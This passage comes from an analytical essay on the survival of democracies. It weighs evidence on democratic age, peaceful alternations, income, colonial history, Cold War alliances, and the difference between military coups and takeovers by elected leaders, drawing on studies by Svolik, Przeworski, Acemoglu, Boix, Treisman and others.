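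In all of these studies, old democracies are safer on average than young ones, and income accounts for much of the difference, although Acemoglu and colleagues deny that income is itself the cause. The studies differ on what happens when a country later becomes richer or poorer. In Svolik's model, income matters at the transition, and a consolidated democracy that later becomes poor stays consolidated. If current income matters instead, that democracy becomes less secure as its economy shrinks.

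Venezuela's democracy was about forty years old at the end of the 1990s, which on age alone implies an 86 percent probability that it was consolidated. But its economy had been declining for most of two decades, so an analyst who used current income would have had reason to lower that figure. The way Venezuela's democracy ended may also matter, since Svolik's 2015 study found that age lowers the risk of coups far more than the risk of takeovers by elected leaders.

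### The habit of changing governments

A democracy's age may be the wrong measure of its experience. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, argued that parties learn from alternation, in which an incumbent loses an election and hands over power. Incumbents will risk an election if they expect to survive a defeat and compete again, which is easier to believe after their opponents have given up office once.

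He tested the idea on about 3,000 elections held up to 2008, grouped into electoral spells, which are periods of regular elections without a coup, civil war or other major violation of the constitution. His 2021 article gives the counts.

| Past alternations in the spell | Spells that reached this number | Broke down before the next alternation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 | 51% |
| 1 | 156 | 26 | 17% |
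| 2 | 102 | 13 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 51 to 17 percent is less impressive than it looks. The first row is not a sample of young democracies, because it includes elections of any kind, many of them held by dictatorships that did not intend to lose. Spells also stay in the first row much longer. By Przeworski's figures, the first alternation took nine elections on average, the second 3.4 and the third 2.3. Averaged over those elections, the risk of breakdown is roughly 7 or 8 percent per election before the first alternation, 5 percent before the second and 6 percent before the third. This correction is crude, because spells that broke down early may have held fewer elections than average, which would make the early risk per election higher. But much of the drop comes from counting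 by alternations instead of elections.

The lower rows are stronger evidence. None of the eighteen spells that passed six alternations broke down, even though some went on for many more elections. In Przeworski's regression, which controls for income and the age of the electoral spell, each past alternation still lowered the estimated risk of breakdown by about a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. Countries whose elections had been interrupted before were at higher risk.

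That second result suggests lasting differences between countries, which could also explain the first. Where losing office is safe for some other reason, such as independent courts or an economy in which politicians can earn a living outside government, parties will often alternate in power and elections will continue. Alternation would then be a sign of a stable democracy rather than the cause of its stability. The regression cannot rule this out. Habit is still a plausible explanation, and unlike age, it includes an account of who learns what.

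The number of alternations that supposedly makes elections safe is uncertain for the same reason as the Argentine income line, since each is set by the highest level at which a democracy has fallen. Chile's elections ended in 1973 after five alternations and Italy's in 1922 after six. Przeworski allows that one might exclude Italy, because its parties had arranged the alternations among themselves. Including France in 1940 raises the threshold to nine. He puts it somewhere between five and nine, so a forecaster can't tell whether a country with seven past alternations is safe.

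### India

India is a later test case for both kinds of experience. Counting from its 1950 constitution, its democracy passed 52 years in 2002, which took it past the 90 percent mark on age alone. By 2014 voters had also replaced the party or coalition leading the national government about eight times. V-Dem now classes India as an electoral autocracy and dates the change to the late 2010s.

A forecast based on income would have been very different. India was among the poorest countries when it became a democracy, with an income well below $1,000 in 1985 dollars, and democracies that poor fell at a rate of 12.5 percent a year in the 1997 data. Przeworski plotted the risk of breakdown against income and found a tight relationship, with India as the one exception. In Svolik's fuller model, India's low income would also lower its chance of being immune, although its parliamentary system would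 raise that chance. If the chance had been 10 percent at the start, surviving for 52 years would have raised it to only 58 percent.

It isn't settled that India's democracy has fallen. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party lost power in the 2004 election, parliament has stayed open, and in 2024 the party lost its majority and had to govern with allies. India is still a democracy under the rules of the 1997 article, and its electoral spell is unbroken by Przeworski's test. Data sets also disagree about its earlier history. Epstein and colleagues count India as having left full democracy and returned, because its Polity score fell during the emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and postponed elections. In their data, India's full democracy was only twenty-some years old in 2002.

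Even if V-Dem is right about India and its verdict counts as a fall, that would be only weak evidence against the age-only model. The model gives a 52-year-old democracy a 3.3 percent chance of falling within fifteen years, so among twenty such democracies we would expect about 0.7 falls, with at least one occurring roughly half the time. As with Hungary, counting India as a fall would also mean applying V-Dem's standard to the whole record, here all 193 spells, which might well shrink the immune share.

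The more serious problem is that the model assumes immunity lasts for life. Under that assumption, a fall in the late 2010s would mean that India had been transitional since 1950 and had survived for nearly seventy years by luck. Indian democracy could instead have been secure in the 1990s and become insecure later. The likelihood has no term for a country that loses its immunity, and both histories would produce the same entry in a list of ages at which democracies fell.

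### Whether immunity can be lost

If each democracy is permanently either immune or vulnerable, India's fall implies that it was never immune and slightly lowers the estimated share of democracies that are. But if immunity can be lost, whatever removed it in India could also be at work in other old democracies, and several might become vulnerable at about the same time. Their long survival would then be evidence about the conditions they had lived under, and would not make them safer once those conditions had gone.

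Przeworski proposed one such change after the American election of 2020, when the loser refused to concede and a crowd invaded Congress. He could find no similar event in any rich democracy with a long history of peaceful alternation, and he suggested polarization as the missing factor. In a model he published with Gonzalo Rivero and Tianyang Xi, parties respect election results only when the difference between winning and losing is neither too small nor too large. If very little is at stake, the losing party can claim victory without meeting damaging resistance. If too much is at stake, it will fight even if fighting would badly hurt it. A country that grew more polarized could pass the upper limit however rich or old its democracy was.

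American attitudes have changed a lot. In 1960, 5 percent of Republican supporters and 4 percent of Democratic supporters said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010 the figures were 49 and 33 percent. Przeworski saw some similar signs in Brazil, India, Hungary, Peru, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela. He offered the idea as an illustration and did not claim it was true, and he noted that polarization has risen in some countries and declined in others.

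Testing this would require a model in which a democracy's risk of falling depends on conditions that change during its lifetime, and measurements of polarization from before each fall. Comparable measures of polarization are rare and cover only recent decades, and most of the falls in Svolik's data happened earlier.

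## Whether wealth itself protects democracy

A rich country's democracy can be safe for reasons other than its wealth. Democracies seldom fall in rich countries, and in Svolik's model those that were richer at their transition are more likely to be immune to falling. Neither result shows how a democracy's risk would change if only its income changed. Three other explanations also fit these results. Democracies that last may grow rich because they last. Something earlier in a country's history may have made it both rich and democratic. Or the decades after 1945, which supply most of the data, may have been unusually favorable to democracy in rich countries.

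### Survival as a source of wealth

A democracy that starts poor must survive long enough to become rich. Suppose that every democracy starts with an income of $3,000 per person, grows by 3 percent a year and faces a 4 percent annual risk of breakdown whatever its income. Reaching the Argentine line of $6,055 takes about 24 years, and by then 62 percent have fallen, all of them below the line. Comparing them with the countries that crossed the line would make wealth look protective. The 1997 comparison of 32 rich democracies with 69 others makes the same error. Comparing breakdowns per country-year avoids it, because the annual risk is 4 percent on both sides of the line.

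It does not remove sorting. Suppose instead that half of the democracies face an 8 percent annual risk of breakdown and the other half none, again whatever their income. The average risk starts at 4 percent. After 24 years, only about 12 percent of the survivors are fragile, and the average risk is just under 1 percent. In country-year data, the risk would fall by three-quarters while income doubled, although income had no effect on any country's risk.

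Sorting of this kind can't explain the whole postwar record, because many of the rich democracies were already rich when the data began. Boix and Stokes grouped the countries in the 1950–1990 data by income on entry. Of the 20 that entered with more than $4,000, 17 were democracies, and all 17 were democracies at the end. Of the 21 democracies that entered with $2,000 or less, six ended as dictatorships. If sorting explains why the 17 were safe, most of it must have happened before 1950.

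Democracy might also make countries richer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors estimated that a transition to democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. Boix and Stokes cite a review of earlier research that found eight results favoring democracies, eight favoring dictatorships and five showing no difference.

Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, tried to establish the direction of the effect with a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one variable improve predictions of another beyond what the second variable's own past provides. Using observations ten years apart, he found that past income helped to predict democracy, but past democracy did not help to predict income. The second finding is weak evidence that democracy has no effect on income, because his estimates of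 that effect are positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. At face value, they imply that moving from the lowest democracy score to the highest raises income by about 17 percent after twenty years, close to the 2019 estimate.

Even a 20 percent gain in income from democracy is too small to explain why richer democracies break down less often. In the 1997 data, the annual risk of breakdown is 5.7 percent at incomes of $1,001–2,000 and 0.8 percent at $6,001–7,000. Incomes in the higher band are about four times those in the lower. Every country in the comparison is also a democracy, so if democracy raised all their incomes equally, the comparison would not change much. It would be misleading only to the extent that older democracies had gained more.

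### Older history as a source of both

Acemoglu and colleagues trace both wealth and democracy to turning points in the distant past, above all European colonization. Where colonizers found large populations to exploit, they built coercive institutions that enriched a small elite and discouraged investment. That elite later had much to lose from democracy and was better able to overthrow it. Where there were few people to exploit, as in North America, settlers obtained land, secure property rights and representative assemblies, which favored both growth and democracy. If this is right, rich democracies last because of the institutions that made them rich, and extra income alone would not make a democracy more likely to survive.

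To test the idea, they used a model with country fixed effects:

*d*(*i*, *t*) = *α* *d*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *γ* *y*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *μ*(*t*) + *δ*(*i*) + *u*(*i*, *t*)

Here *d* is the democracy score of country *i* in period *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is the logarithm of its income. *μ*(*t*) covers whatever affects all countries in a period, and *u* covers everything else. The fixed effect, *δ*(*i*), is a separate constant for each country that absorbs every influence, measured or not, that stays the same throughout the study, such as geography or a colonial past. The coefficient *γ* therefore depends on changes within countries. It shows whether a country becomes more democratic than is usual for it after becoming richer than is usual for it, allowing for worldwide trends.

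In data from 1960 to 2000 at five-year intervals, the estimate of *γ* was 0.073 (standard error 0.010) without fixed effects and 0.008 (standard error 0.034) with them. The same four economists reached a similar result in *Income and Democracy* (2008). Boix reprints that article's estimates of −0.006 for five-year intervals and 0.007 for ten-year intervals, both much smaller than their standard errors.

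Acemoglu and colleagues deny that the effect vanished only because fixed effects make the estimate less precise. They write that the estimate from the simple comparison, 0.073, lies just outside two standard errors of the fixed-effects estimate. By their own figures it lies just inside, because that range extends to 0.076, so the fixed-effects estimate can't rule out an effect that large. Two other methods, described in the 2009 version of the paper, support their case better. Both gave negative estimates and in most cases ruled out an effect of that size.

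These results concern the level of democracy, which combines transitions to democracy with breakdowns. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore examined breakdowns separately, in three ways:

- They grouped democracies at five-year intervals between 1955 and 1990. Those poorer than the world average had more coups than richer ones. Those poorer than their own average for the period did not have more coups than those richer than their own average.
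- They replaced each country's score with the lower of its current and previous scores, so that only declines counted. With fixed effects, income had no significant effect on these declines.
- They built a model that estimates two probabilities together, that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and that a democracy survives. This kind of model can't reliably estimate a separate constant for every country, so they let each country's starting risk depend on its average income. Changes in income then had no significant effect on either probability.

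They obtained the same result for 1875 to 2000, using observations 25 years apart, but only 25 or 30 countries had enough data.

They also tested whether history explained the fixed effects. Among former colonies, population density in 1500, limits on the executive at independence and the date of independence explained 63 percent of the differences in the fixed effects. Treisman (2020) replied in *Economic Development and Democracy* that colonial history and the origin of a country's legal system predict less than a fifth of the variation in regimes today. Panama and Indonesia, where many European settlers died and colonial institutions were among the worst, have been democracies for decades. Both percentages could be right if the influence of colonial institutions fades, since a fixed effect describes a country's average over forty years and Treisman's figure describes its current regime.

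### Countries whose regime never changes

Sweden remained a democracy from 1960 to 2000, while its income more than doubled. Because its democracy score did not change, a fixed-effects test can't show whether wealth kept Sweden democratic or whether its democracy would have lasted even if the country had stayed poor.

Some nonlinear models drop countries whose democracy scores stay at the maximum. Linear models keep them, but these countries tend to pull the estimated effect of income toward zero because their incomes rose and their scores did not. Their scores could not rise, however, and if wealth protected democracy, we would expect these countries to remain democratic. Treisman cites a study by Benhabib and colleagues that allowed for this ceiling and found a larger effect of development on democracy.

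The fixed-effects estimates thus depend heavily on countries that changed regime, few of which were rich. Argentina, which changed regime several times, first became at least minimally competitive in 1912, by Treisman's account, with an income per person of almost $7,000 in 2011 dollars. It then switched back and forth until 1983, when its income was close to $13,000, and has stayed democratic since. Its democracy seems to have become safer as the country grew richer. But Acemoglu and colleagues say their results are consistent with O'Donnell's argument that growth in Argentina helped to bring about a coup.

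A fixed-effects test addresses a narrower question than forecasters usually ask. It compares a democracy with the same country at other times, when its income may have been 20 or 50 percent higher or lower. The income finding comes from comparing countries whose incomes differ by a factor of five or ten. Wealth could have a strong effect over that larger range that is still hard to detect within countries. But comparisons between countries can't separate the effect of wealth from that of everything else that has long distinguished rich countries from poor ones.

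### Germany and the interwar years

A record that starts in 1950 leaves out the two decades in which European democracy did worst. Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850 by combining two sources and counting a country as a democracy if it had competitive elections, an accountable executive and votes for at least half of its men. They reported that income reduced the risk of breakdown much less before 1925 than after 1945. Their coefficients imply these annual risks:

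| Period | Risk at $1,000 | Risk at $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1924 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1925–1944 | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 1945–1990 | 8.3% | 3.1% |

Before 1925, democracies seldom fell at any income, so wealth had little risk to reduce. Between 1925 and 1944, the risk of collapse declined with income about as steeply as it did after the war. This is evidence against the simplest objection to the postwar data, that income gave no protection between the wars, but it is weak because the standard errors for the interwar years are about as large as the estimates or larger.

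The most important interwar case is Germany, where Hitler took power in 1933. Przeworski and Limongi gave a rough figure of $1,474 for German income that year. In their postwar data, democracies in that income band fell at a rate of 5.7 percent a year, so the collapse of German democracy would be unsurprising. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates most later studies use, puts the figure at about $3,600 in 1990 dollars, or roughly $3,000 in 1985 dollars, which is twice as much. Postwar democracies with incomes around $3,000 fell at a rate of 3 or 4 percent a year. Even the higher estimate is only half of the Argentine line, so Germany is not an exception to the claim that no democracy fell above that line before 1990.

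Germany was one of the richest countries of its time. By Maddison's figures, its income per person in 1933 was about three-quarters of the American level. The Depression had raised that ratio by hitting the United States especially hard, but even in 1929 it was nearly three-fifths. Argentina's income per person in 1975 was only about half of the American level. So if wealth relative to other countries is what matters, Germany's fall is a more serious counterexample than Argentina's.

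In *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), the political scientist Sheri Berman writes that an earlier generation of theorists studied the collapse of democracy in western Europe, especially Germany, when the region was the most economically advanced and highly educated in the world. She argues that American political science neglected their work and was therefore less prepared to see the vulnerability of Western democracies. Her argument is about warning signs that scholars missed and does not depend on the level of German income in today's prices.

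Przeworski's explanations for the income finding mostly concern absolute wealth, because they depend on how much people value extra income or fear losing what they have. Relative wealth could matter if citizens judged their institutions by comparing their country with others. The models with fixed effects can't distinguish between the two because they use the logarithm of income and a separate term for each period. Dividing every country's income by the world average therefore changes only the period terms and leaves *γ* unchanged.

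Some evidence suggests that the link between a given absolute income and democracy has changed over time. According to Boix, at least 86 percent of countries with incomes above $4,000 in 1996 dollars were democracies between 1850 and 1940. After the Second World War, the share reached 80 percent only among countries with incomes of $10,000 or more. This shift is consistent with the idea that relative wealth matters. But the share of democracies also depends on how long dictatorships last, and the Cold War kept many dictatorships in place.

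The difference matters for countries now in the middle of the world income distribution, many of which are richer than Argentina was in 1975. If absolute wealth protects democracy, growth has already made them fairly safe, but if relative wealth does, they may be no safer than middle-income countries were fifty years ago.

### American alliances and the Cold War

In Boix's theory, a democratic great power with a hostile rival may prefer a friendly dictator in a poor allied country, because it fears that democracy there will lead to revolution and a change of sides. It tends to support democracy in richer allies, where democracy is likely to be stable. He cites American support for dictatorships in Latin America at the height of the Cold War, and for democracy in southern Europe in the late 1970s and in South Korea and Taiwan in the late 1980s. Such a policy would make poor democracies fall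 and rich ones last even if income had no effect on politics inside those countries.

Boix classified the years since 1800 by the great powers' regimes and alliances, and estimated how strongly income protected democracies in each kind of international order. A positive estimate means that democracies broke down less often at higher incomes.

| International order | Years | Effect of log income |
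|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 1918–32 and 1991–2000 | 0.060 |
| Polarized between democracies and dictatorships | 1933–90 | 0.055 |
| Alliances across regime types | 1849–1917 | 0.024 |
| Authoritarian | 1800–48 | −0.027 |

Income protected democracies slightly more strongly under a democratic order than under a polarized one, so the Cold War does not stand out here. But the categories are poorly suited to comparing the interwar and postwar years, because the polarized order includes both the rise of Nazi Germany and the Cold War, and the democratic order includes both the 1920s and the 1990s. If income's protective effect differed before and after 1945, these averages might not show it.

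Alliances with the United States give a more direct test. Outside the Cold War, American allies had fewer democratic breakdowns. During the Cold War the estimate changes sign, which suggests that allies were, if anything, more likely to lose their democracies. This is evidence against a general protective effect of American alliances. It does not refute Boix's theory, because the average over all allies combines rich NATO members with poor countries where the United States supported dictators. A proper test would require estimating whether the effect of an American alliance on democratic survival varied with the ally's income.

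Sweden, Switzerland, Ireland, Austria and Finland were rich democracies that stayed out of NATO during the Cold War, and all five remained democratic. They are a useful check on the alliance explanation, but a weak one, because they were few and most had NATO members as neighbors.

### The evidence that wealth is a cause

Boix's main reply to Acemoglu and colleagues was that their data covered too little history. He applied country and period effects to data from 1820 to 2000, when most of today's rich countries became democracies. With observations ten years apart, he estimated *γ* at 0.124, with a standard error of 0.038. His sample had 148 countries, compared with 25 in the long-run test by Acemoglu and colleagues that used the same democracy index. He concluded that doubling a country's income eventually raises its democracy score by 0.2. Because doubling income raises its natural logarithm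 by only 0.69, his figures imply a smaller but still substantial rise of about 0.14.

Boix also used instruments to separate cause from correlation. These are variables that affect income but affect democracy only through income. One was the income of a country's trading partners. Another combined the passage of time with genetic distance between populations, which he used as a proxy for how slowly technology spreads. The other two combined a country's relative income in 1850 with either later world growth or the passage of time. In seven of eight versions of the test, income had a substantial positive effect on democracy.

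Treisman says that the agreement among the instruments increases confidence in a causal relationship. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four instruments depend on long-standing differences between countries, where Acemoglu and colleagues would expect to find a common cause of wealth and democracy. Boix points out that these differences were unrelated to democracy in 1850. But hardly any country was democratic then, so a trait that would later favor democracy could not yet have shown its effect.

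Boix's evidence is weaker for breakdowns alone. When he includes country and period effects, his basic estimates of how much income protects democracy are smaller than their standard errors. They are significant only when he tests them together with extra terms for incomes above $3,000, $6,000 and $10,000.

Treisman argued that the effect of income appears over ten or twenty years, but not necessarily over one or five. He used five definitions of democracy, again with country and period effects, and estimated how much a tenfold rise in income increases the chance that a democracy remains a democracy at the end of each interval. Standard errors are in parentheses.

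| Definition of democracy | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity score of 6 or more | 0.05 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.15) | 0.61 (0.22) | 1.42 (0.37) |
| Competitive elections | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.03 (0.13) | 0.05 (0.20) | 1.28 (0.43) |
| The same, with votes for half of men | 0.02 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.22) | 1.41 (0.49) |
| The same, with votes for all men | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.24) | 1.03 (0.47) |
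| Liberal democracy (V-Dem) | −0.08 (0.04) | −0.13 (0.10) | −0.11 (0.17) | 1.01 (0.53) |

Income has a large positive effect on democratic survival over twenty years under all five definitions, but over ten years the effect is clear only under the first. Treisman describes the ten-year results as generally strong, which fits his estimates for transitions to democracy much better than his estimates for survival.

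The effect of income is barely visible after ten years but very large after twenty, and this difference needs an explanation. The twenty-year data contain only 57 to 147 observations, depending on the definition, so a few countries or dates could strongly influence the result. One of the twenty-year intervals, counted from 1820, runs from 1920 to 1940 and spans almost the whole interwar collapse. The estimates are also implausibly large. Under the Polity definition, Treisman calculates that raising income from $2,000 to $10,000 increases a democracy's chance of still being one after twenty years from about zero to certainty. India remained a democracy for decades at incomes close to the lower figure.

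Other studies have tested whether income still predicts democratic survival after controlling for rival explanations. Alemán and Yang (2011), in *A Duration Analysis of Democratic Transitions and Authoritarian Backslides*, compared economic, institutional and social explanations using data from 1970 to 1999. They found that a high level of development was by far the best protection against a return to dictatorship, while political turmoil and a large security apparatus increased the danger. In *Extreme Bounds of Democracy* (2013), Martin Gassebner, Michael Lamla and James Vreeland tested 59 proposed causes in more than three million regressions. Income was one of the most robust predictors of democratic survival, but not of transitions to democracy. These results make it unlikely that the income finding depends on one researcher's choice of control variables, but they can't rule out a common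 cause that none of the variables measures.

If development does protect democracy, income may not be the part that matters. Boix and Stokes argued that the real cause was greater equality, which makes democracy less costly for the rich. When they added land ownership and education to their model, the estimated effect of income on democratic stability fell by about a third. Adding the share of people living in cities or working outside agriculture brought the total reduction to more than half, though the sample also shrank. But Alemán and Yang found no significant relationship between income inequality and the stability of democracies, using data that covered far more of the developing world than earlier studies. Education is a plausible alternative. Treisman suggests that educated citizens are better able to monitor their leaders and organize resistance. A country that suddenly became rich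 from oil would gain little of this protection.

### Breakdown and democratization

Researchers agree much more about what makes democracies break down than about what creates them. Przeworski and Limongi denied that development brings down dictatorships, while Boix, Stokes, Treisman, and Epstein and colleagues found that it does. Alemán and Yang found that opposition movements were the main driver of democratization. But all of them found that richer democracies break down less often than poorer ones. Acemoglu and colleagues found the same when they left out the controls for country differences. In their model of regime change, wealth was more strongly related to the survival of democracies than to the fall of dictatorships.

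Researchers agree that richer democracies are less likely to fall than poorer ones. They still dispute whether a particular democracy becomes safer as it grows richer, and the fixed-effects evidence is too imprecise to settle the question. A forecaster can therefore use income to judge which democracies are at greater risk, but has much weaker grounds for predicting how a boom or a depression would change the risk in one country.

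Wealth and history support the same forecast for a country such as Sweden, which has long been both rich and democratic, but they can support different forecasts for South Korea or Taiwan, which became rich within a few decades. If wealth protects democracy, both should now be about as safe as other countries with similar incomes. If older institutions explain why rich democracies have survived, the two countries' present incomes are a much weaker guide to their risk. If American support protected rich democracies, both could become less safe without becoming poorer. But American support could not explain why democracy survived in the United States itself, which had no stronger democratic ally to protect it.

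## Military coups and takeovers by elected leaders

A democracy can fall to its army or to the government it elected, and the same conditions may not protect it from both. Wealth might prevent a coup, for example, without stopping a president from packing the electoral commission with allies. Most studies of income and democratic survival count both kinds of breakdown together.

*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014) separates military coups from takeovers by elected leaders. Svolik codes a breakdown as a coup if armed or security forces helped to remove an elected government by violence or the threat of it. He codes it as an incumbent takeover if an elected leader undermined democracy, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. In a summary of the study, *The hunt for stable democracy* (Svolik 2014), he counts 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, of which 55 were coups and 27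 were takeovers. Of the other eight, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

The balance between military coups and takeovers by elected leaders differs in other databases. Treisman applied Svolik's two definitions to the breakdowns in the Polity and Freedom House data and compared the results with the Lexical Index's own classification.

| Data | Coups | Takeovers | Other |
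|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik, 1789–2008 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| Lexical Index, from the early 1800s | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Polity, from the early 1800s | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Freedom House, from 1972 | 23% | 76% | 1% |

Freedom House's figures start too late to include many of the coups of the early Cold War. An elected government can also lose its "free" rating through abuses that other databases would not count as a breakdown. Some cases could be classed as either a coup or a takeover by an elected leader. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and suspended supreme court justices, and the army then removed him. Treisman counts this as a takeover because the president acted first.

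Coups have become much rarer. Brownlee and Miao estimate that since 2000 a democracy's annual risk of a coup has been 0.9 percentage points lower than before, while its risk of a takeover by its elected leader has been 0.6 points higher. Treisman finds that takeovers now outnumber coups, but he attributes this to the drop in coups and does not consider the rate of takeovers historically unusual. In *Reply to Fiscella*, Rau and Stokes (2025) do find a distinct rise in democratic erosion over the past 25 years, but they count erosion whether or not it ends in breakdown, so they and Treisman could both be right.

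### An age at which the risk of a coup drops

In the split-population model of 2008, a democracy is either immune from the start or never immune. Svolik's 2015 study instead uses a change-point model, which looks for an age at which risk falls sharply and stays low. In the simplest version, the annual risk is *p*₁ before some age *τ* and *p*₂ from then on. Suppose that *d*₁ coups occur in the *n*₁ country-years before that age and *d*₂ in the *n*₂ country-years after it. The likelihood of the data is then

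*p*₁^*d*₁ (1 − *p*₁)^(*n*₁ − *d*₁) × *p*₂^*d*₂ (1 − *p*₂)^(*n*₂ − *d*₂)

The researcher calculates this for each possible *τ* and checks whether two levels of risk fit the data clearly better than one. Svolik says democracies have consolidated only if the drop is large, lasting and statistically significant.

He found that the risk of a coup falls from about 1 in 33 a year in a new democracy to 1 in 200 after about two decades. At the higher rate, 46 percent of democracies would suffer a coup within twenty years, compared with 10 percent at the lower. He found no such drop for takeovers by elected leaders, and he describes the concentration of power in the executive as a persistent threat.

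The drop in coups does not necessarily mean that any democracy became safer. If 30 percent of new democracies face a 10 percent risk of a coup every year and the rest face none, the average risk among those that survive is 3 percent at first, 1.3 percent after ten years and 0.5 percent after twenty. The average falls only because coups remove the vulnerable democracies, yet this reproduces both of Svolik's figures. Such a decline would be gradual, whereas the model is designed to detect a sudden one, but 55 coups may be too few to distinguish the two.

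If some democracies are much more vulnerable than others to takeovers by elected leaders, sorting should lower the average risk of these takeovers too. If that risk really does not fall with age, democracies must either differ less in their vulnerability to takeovers than in their vulnerability to coups, or become more vulnerable to takeovers as they age.

### What a pooled record hides

Combining coups and takeovers by elected leaders can make older democracies appear safer from both, even when only the risk of coups falls with age. If takeovers end 0.7 percent of democracies each year at every age, and coup risk follows Svolik's estimates, the total annual risk falls from 3.7 percent in new democracies to 1.2 percent in those older than twenty. The decline comes entirely from coups. Takeovers make up about a fifth of the risk in a new democracy and nearly three-fifths in an old one.

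The Argentine income line is also weaker evidence about takeovers by elected leaders than about military coups. Soldiers carried out or backed all nine of the breakdowns above $3,000 in Przeworski and Limongi's data, including the closure of parliament by Uruguay's president, so the line marks the income above which armies had not overthrown a democracy. The 1997 coding rules also backdate or leave out some takeovers by elected leaders.

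Since 1990, elected leaders have caused most of the disputed democratic breakdowns above the income line, in Turkey, Hungary, Venezuela and the Maldives. Brownlee and Miao wrote in 2022 that democracies above the line still appeared safe from coups, although Thailand's 2014 coup was nearly an exception. They added that wealth had not always stopped takeovers by chief executives.

Treisman lists the richest democracy to have fallen according to each of several databases, leaving out foreign occupations: Hungary in 2018, with an income of $26,000 in 2011 dollars, Malaysia in 2014 ($22,000) and Turkey in 2018 ($19,000). Elected governments were in charge in all three. The oldest democracies to fall were Greece in 1915, after 52 years, Venezuela in 2008, after 51, and India in 2019, after 43. Elected governments were responsible in Venezuela and India, while in Greece the king forced out the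 elected prime minister. The databases disagree about whether several of these six democracies fell at all, but none was lost to a conventional military coup.

### Whether age protects against takeovers

Svolik's result for takeovers rests on 27 cases, so few that a real decline could easily go undetected. Suppose that half of all democratic country-years come before a democracy turns twenty and half after. If the risk of takeovers never changed, we would expect 13 or 14 of the 27 in the older half. If it dropped sixfold, as the risk of coups did, we would expect about four, and a standard test would almost always detect the difference. If it only halved, we would expect nine, and the test would miss the change more than half of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the risk of takeovers does not fall as steeply with age as the risk of coups, but it can't rule out a smaller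 decline.

Treisman found some evidence that democratic experience also reduces the risk of takeovers by elected leaders. He modeled coups and takeovers separately in three databases, controlling for income, growth and other factors. In the Freedom House data, each doubling of a country's years of democratic experience reduced the risk of a takeover by about 28 percent. The effect was also significant in the Polity data, though implausibly large, and was in the same direction but not significant in the Lexical Index. For coups, the effect was significant only in the Polity data. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that age protects against coups alone. But Treisman also counts experience from earlier spells of democracy, and his model assumes a smooth effect, whereas Svolik looks for a break.

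Ko Maeda's *Two Modes of Democratic Breakdown* (2010) distinguished democracies ended by insiders, such as elected leaders, from those ended by outsiders, such as the military, and compared them with a competing-risks analysis. In such an analysis, a democracy faces both risks at once, and whichever event happens first ends its exposure to the other. To estimate the risk of takeovers by elected leaders, the researcher treats a democracy that falls to a coup as censored from that date. This works only if, given the factors in the model, that democracy would have faced the same risk of a takeover as those still standing.

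Egypt shows why that assumption may fail. Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in 2012, then gave himself broad executive and legislative powers by decree and replaced key generals and judges. The army removed him in July 2013. Svolik points out that nobody will know whether Morsi would have allowed another competitive election. If coups often remove governments that are already attacking democracy, the recorded number of takeovers understates how many leaders would have succeeded without the coups. The decline in coups could then raise the number of takeovers even if leaders became no more ambitious.

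Svolik found that coups were most likely in former military dictatorships and during the Cold War. Takeovers were more common in new democracies that were rich in natural resources or had presidential constitutions. Treisman cites Maeda as one of those who argue that presidential systems make it easier for an executive to subvert democracy. In Treisman's models, the risk of a takeover is 32 to 58 percent higher under a presidential system, depending on the database, but none of these estimates is statistically significant.

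### Income and each kind of breakdown

Svolik and Treisman both find that poor and stagnant economies raise the risk of coups and takeovers. In Treisman's models, doubling a country's income reduces the risk of a coup by 42 to 47 percent and of a takeover by 26 to 54 percent. The estimates based on Freedom House data are not significant for coups or takeovers, but those based on the other two databases are significant for both.

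The income finding therefore applies to takeovers by elected leaders as well as to coups. At the rate of 0.7 percent a year in the example above, there would have been about seven takeovers in the roughly 1,000 country-years that democracies had spent above the Argentine line by 1999, but none is recorded. Coding rules might have hidden one or two, but probably not seven.

Most of this evidence comes from countries much poorer than the United States or Germany. Brownlee and Miao report that 73 percent of the breakdowns from 2000 to 2019 happened in countries with less than half of Argentina's 1975 income. Models such as Treisman's extrapolate from poorer democracies to richer ones. If wealth stops protecting against takeovers above some income level, this would be hard to detect from the few known cases.

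### From decline to breakdown

A coup can end a democracy in a day, but a takeover by an elected leader often lasts years, during which the opposition, the courts or the voters may stop it. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides a democracy's resilience into two stages, first avoiding a serious decline and then avoiding breakdown if a decline begins.

The measure is V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode of decline starts when a country's score drops by at least 0.01 in a year and counts only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score recovers by a set amount or has not dropped for five years. A democracy counts as broken down if it becomes a closed autocracy, or if it becomes an electoral autocracy and stays one for at least one election or five years.

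The study found 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in 4,374 country-years at risk, or about 2.2 percent a year. Of these, 59 began after 1992. New episodes were more than five times as frequent after 1992 as before, largely because there were many more democracies. The two periods contained similar numbers of democratic country-years at risk, so the annual risk for each democracy rose by only about 60 percent.

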